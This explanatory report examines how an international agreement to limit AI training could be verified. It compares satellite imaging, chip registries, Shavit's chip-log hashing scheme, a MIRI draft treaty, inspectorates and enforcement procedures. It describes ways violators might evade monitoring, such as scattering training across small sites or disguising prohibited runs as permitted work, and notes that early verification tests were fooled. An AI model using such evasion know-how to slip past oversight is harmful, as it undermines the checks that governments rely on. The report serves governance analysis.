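Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement use satellites to find or confirm large data centers and leave the rest to inspectors, records and devices at the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found satellite surveillance in six. On-site inspectors and a register of chip locations each appear in seven.

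### From chip logs to a draft treaty

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposed a verification design that much later work builds on. At random moments, each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Developers would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask for the record that explains each copy, and rerun short segments of training to test whether the record was genuine.

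The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each copy was made. American air monitors with a published schedule had a similar weakness, since pollution was lower on the days they ran.

Inspectors would learn which chips exist from a registry that records their owners, starting at the factory. Shavit treats detecting data centers only as a second layer of assurance, in case chips are missing from the registry. The design sets no limit of its own, but inspectors could use it to check compliance with rules on computation, training data or a model's test scores.

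Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to police a limit of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. A 30-day run of that size would occupy about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,900. To have a 90% chance of sampling one of them, inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 chips a month. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors as a limit of 10^25.

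The method reliably catches only runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run crosses the limit does not show a violation. It also depends on records that a cheat cannot forge. Researchers had found ways to fool early versions of the test by 2023, and Baker and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in 2025.

Baker and colleagues say monitors must check both that declared chips are doing what their owners report and that nobody is using undeclared chips on a large scale. They propose six main sources of evidence, with satellite images as a supplement. For declared chips, power sensors could show whether the reported work accounts for all the computing done. Some of these sensors would fit existing chips, but violators could probably get around them until much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews need far less preparation. The paper sets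 no particular limit and covers any use of thousands of advanced chips over several months.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives satellites a similarly modest role. Images can show in broad terms what a country is investing in computing and power, but outsiders cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across small data centers with little loss of efficiency. It still concludes that countries could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose devices in data centers and build a shared facility where both sides could analyze sensitive records safely.

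The most specific limits are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility with continuous on-site monitoring.

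Scher and colleagues rate how useful satellites would be for checking clusters of different sizes in another country. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, they would be about two and a half times as long.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Target date for registering clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | very useful | day 1 |
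| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | little or no use | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | little or no use | year 2 |

Satellites are thus very useful only for clusters more than 600 times the registration threshold. For clusters of around 100, the draft relies on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. Its main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, but an appendix expects registering the smallest ones to take two years. That delay is tolerable only because a cluster of 16 would need two years to reach the limit.

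### How AI compares with the earlier regimes

An AI agreement resembles each of the earlier regimes in some respects and differs from all of them in others.

| Regime | What a sensor can see | How violators hide | What follows detection | Who controls the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaties | silos, launchers, large radars | covers, mobile launchers, encrypted telemetry | protests, refusal to sign new treaties | the two parties |
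| Nuclear non-proliferation | buildings, but often not their purpose | disguised or underground plants | demands for inspection, sanctions, sometimes bombing | governments and companies |
| Brazilian forest law | the clearing itself | small plots, false land claims, cattle laundering | fines, embargoes, loss of credit | mainly Brazil's space institute |
| Emissions rules | gas in the air, but not always its source | false readings, dirtier air on unmonitored days | some raids and repairs, many unanswered alerts | space agencies, companies, research stations |
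| A possible AI agreement | large data centers, but not their computations | small or scattered sites in ordinary buildings | unsettled in most proposals | governments and companies |

Missile treaties are a useful comparison for verifying computing capacity, since a very large data center is about as hard to hide as a silo, but not for verifying what the chips are doing. A data center is lawful until somebody uses it for a prohibited training run, so a satellite image of one doesn't show a violation the way an image of a clearing in a Brazilian reserve does.

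Nuclear programs are closer to AI in this respect. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power plant or for a bomb. But nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can collect later, as they did at the site of Syria's bombed reactor. Training a model leaves no such residue in the building. The copies Shavit wants chips to save are meant to give inspectors similar evidence.

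Chips would be easier to hide than a forest clearing, because a rancher has to cut down trees in the open, while a developer can use existing buildings. Chips also resemble mobile missiles, and tracking chips from the factory applies the same idea as monitoring the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk.

Brazil's penalties are a good model for governments policing their own companies, but they are poorly suited to cases where the government is the violator, because no higher authority can fine it or embargo its land. When monitoring carries no penalty, its findings can go unanswered, as most methane alerts do.

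The United States and China both have reconnaissance satellites, as the two parties to the 1972 agreements did. Most other members of an AI treaty would depend on allies or on commercial images. The American government persuaded companies to withhold such images during the 2026 war with Iran.

### Writing rules for chips with two uses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the dual-use problem is harder for AI than for chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ingredients with ordinary industrial uses, though a chemist can at least identify those from a sample.

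Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting something that monitors can count, whatever its use. A cap on the number of chips in a country would work like the 1972 freeze on launchers. Monitors would not need to know what the chips were computing, but the cap would also restrict every lawful use. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep running existing models, so monitors under their treaty would need access to the chips to tell whether they were running a model or training one.

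The draft avoids arguments about motive by presuming that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. SALT II's counting rules for missiles with multiple warheads used a similar presumption. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, left the Soviet Union able to argue about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The draft also allows exemptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology, if the treaty's technical body approves them.

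Engineers might also make chips for lawful uses physically different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a model writes for its users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. SALT II's rules for bombers also relied on physical differences, which satellites could photograph, but checking a data center's cables requires going inside.

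Bans on interference and concealment are easy to copy, and Scher and colleagues reuse the 1972 promises almost word for word, but they leave out the exemption for existing construction practices. Because every data center has a roof and Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, a rival could call an ordinary building deliberate concealment. The draft also counts cyber capabilities among a party's national technical means. Unless the parties agree that cyber spying is unlawful, the ban on interference could be read as barring them from keeping foreign spies out of their own networks. Neither ban helps much with dual use, because a developer can disguise a prohibited run as permitted work without changing anything a satellite could see.

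Declarations help more, because if the parties must register every cluster above a certain size, an undeclared one is a breach even if it trains only medical models. Scher and colleagues would have governments update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A satellite image of cooling towers at an unlisted building would justify a visit, much as a tenth launcher at a base with nine declared ones would have under START. However, the register would not reveal misuse of declared chips, and a violator might find it easier to misuse those than to hide a new site.

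An agreement can deal with some of the remaining doubt by fixing the response in advance. Under the draft, if monitors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. Delay then harms the suspect more than the enforcer, as with Brazil's embargoes on cleared land. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the only measure that would remain reliable if all other checks on declared chips failed.

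### An inspectorate that doesn't wait for an accusation

In the Uppsala database of arms control treaties, inspectors in two-party agreements work for the other party in 95% of cases. In agreements with more members, they work for an international institution in 47% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own permanent inspectorate, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. Findings from a neutral body would also be harder to dismiss as political. However, the percentages only reflect which arrangements governments have accepted and don't measure how well each one detects cheating.

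Their inspectorate would continuously monitor data such as electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. An unusual pattern of computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments have been reluctant to accuse countries with a powerful patron. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

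Automatic triggers would also respond to false alarms. If the inspectorate monitored 1,000 data centers, and each had a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm on any given day, there would be about 365 false alarms a year. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so most alarms would have to lead first to a less demanding step, such as a request for records.

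Staffing would be another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes almost the opposite approach to challenge inspections. Each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

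### The price of better monitoring

Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Evidence detailed enough to prove compliance may also reveal valuable secrets. If negotiators restrict the evidence, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more access. AI worsens the dilemma because software better at finding violations in the data is also better at finding secrets in it.

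Daley adds that such a treaty is plausible only if each country wants warning of what the other is doing. They might want this if each expects the race to continue and doubts that a small lead would last. A country that expected to gain a permanent advantage would have no reason to warn its rival. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other, and he thinks a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint.

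Earlier proposals suggest ways to ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. Shavit would have developers hand over only hashes of their training records at first. The full records would go into an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, and inspectors would learn only whether the checks had passed. Harack and colleagues also believe that modern cryptography can protect both parties. These methods could help with training records, but Baker and colleagues think governments still need to build the clusters.

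Cryptography also cannot hide where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want to concentrate chips in fewer places, partly because they would be easier to disable there. But an adversary could use a register of those places to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure prevents most arms control.

Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because whoever built it first would probably lose control of it and everyone would die. Leaders who believed that would want warning even if their own country were ahead. But Scher and colleagues write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Better sensors would do little to make either government more worried.

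### Who responds to a breach, and how fast

Baker and colleagues leave enforcement out of their analysis, although some of their devices could block prohibited uses directly. Koopmanschap and Barten found remote off-switches for chips in four of the eight proposals they compared. In Daley's example, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for handling complaints. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

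Any party may also take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. It is supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. The council reviews the action afterward, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action was measured. When one of the two leading powers is the suspect, its rival could therefore have to choose between relying on a blocked council and attacking a nuclear-armed state. Iklé's doubt about whether the victims of cheating would respond applies especially to this case.

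Military force can also end the monitoring an agreement depends on. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions. More than a year later, the IAEA still could not establish where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

The draft's deadlines are short for diplomacy, but they leave enough time for a large cluster to complete several training runs. A suspect site must open to inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. If the council first waits the five days allowed for an explanation, access takes about six days, even if the council then decides immediately. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete five training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster of 1,000 could complete half of one.

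But crossing the limit may not be dangerous in itself, because Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training computation of models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin. If a dangerous model took 10^27 FLOP to train, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years, so finding the cluster within a few months would be soon enough. With 100,000, training would take about four months. With a million, it would take 12 days, so finding the cluster after a few weeks would be too late. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would actually take, and the amount falls as training methods improve.

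A site with a million H100-equivalents would almost certainly be on the register, so the greater danger there is that a government expels the inspectors and starts training openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place makes such a breakout faster. They estimate that if the parties dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

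Satellites can give the longest warning when a large site is still under construction, as with the radars covered by the ABM Treaty. Once chips are running, the warning has to come from people or devices inside the building.

### Research that leaves little to photograph

Scher and colleagues would ban research that substantially improves general-purpose AI, so that better training methods don't undermine the limit on computation. They would also ban work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient chips, partly because it could make data centers easier to hide.

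Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with bans on such research. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such a cluster would also be legal under the draft treaty, which allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities.

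Larger experiments are more likely to be detected. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so it is also feasible to interview many of them.

Most of the 28 measures in Scher's catalog focus on people, code and declared chips. For secret projects, he gives whistleblowers the highest priority. A possible model is the US program for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Organizations that declare themselves could have resident auditors, and AI tools could scan their code for banned work. Intelligence agencies could still search for secret projects, but would have fewer physical signs to look for than when they search for nuclear weapons.

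The draft treaty requires governments to impose penalties that deter banned research, but lets each government decide what those penalties are. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. By the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems may be doing much of the research. Copies of these systems would be harder to find than human researchers, but closely monitoring declared systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.
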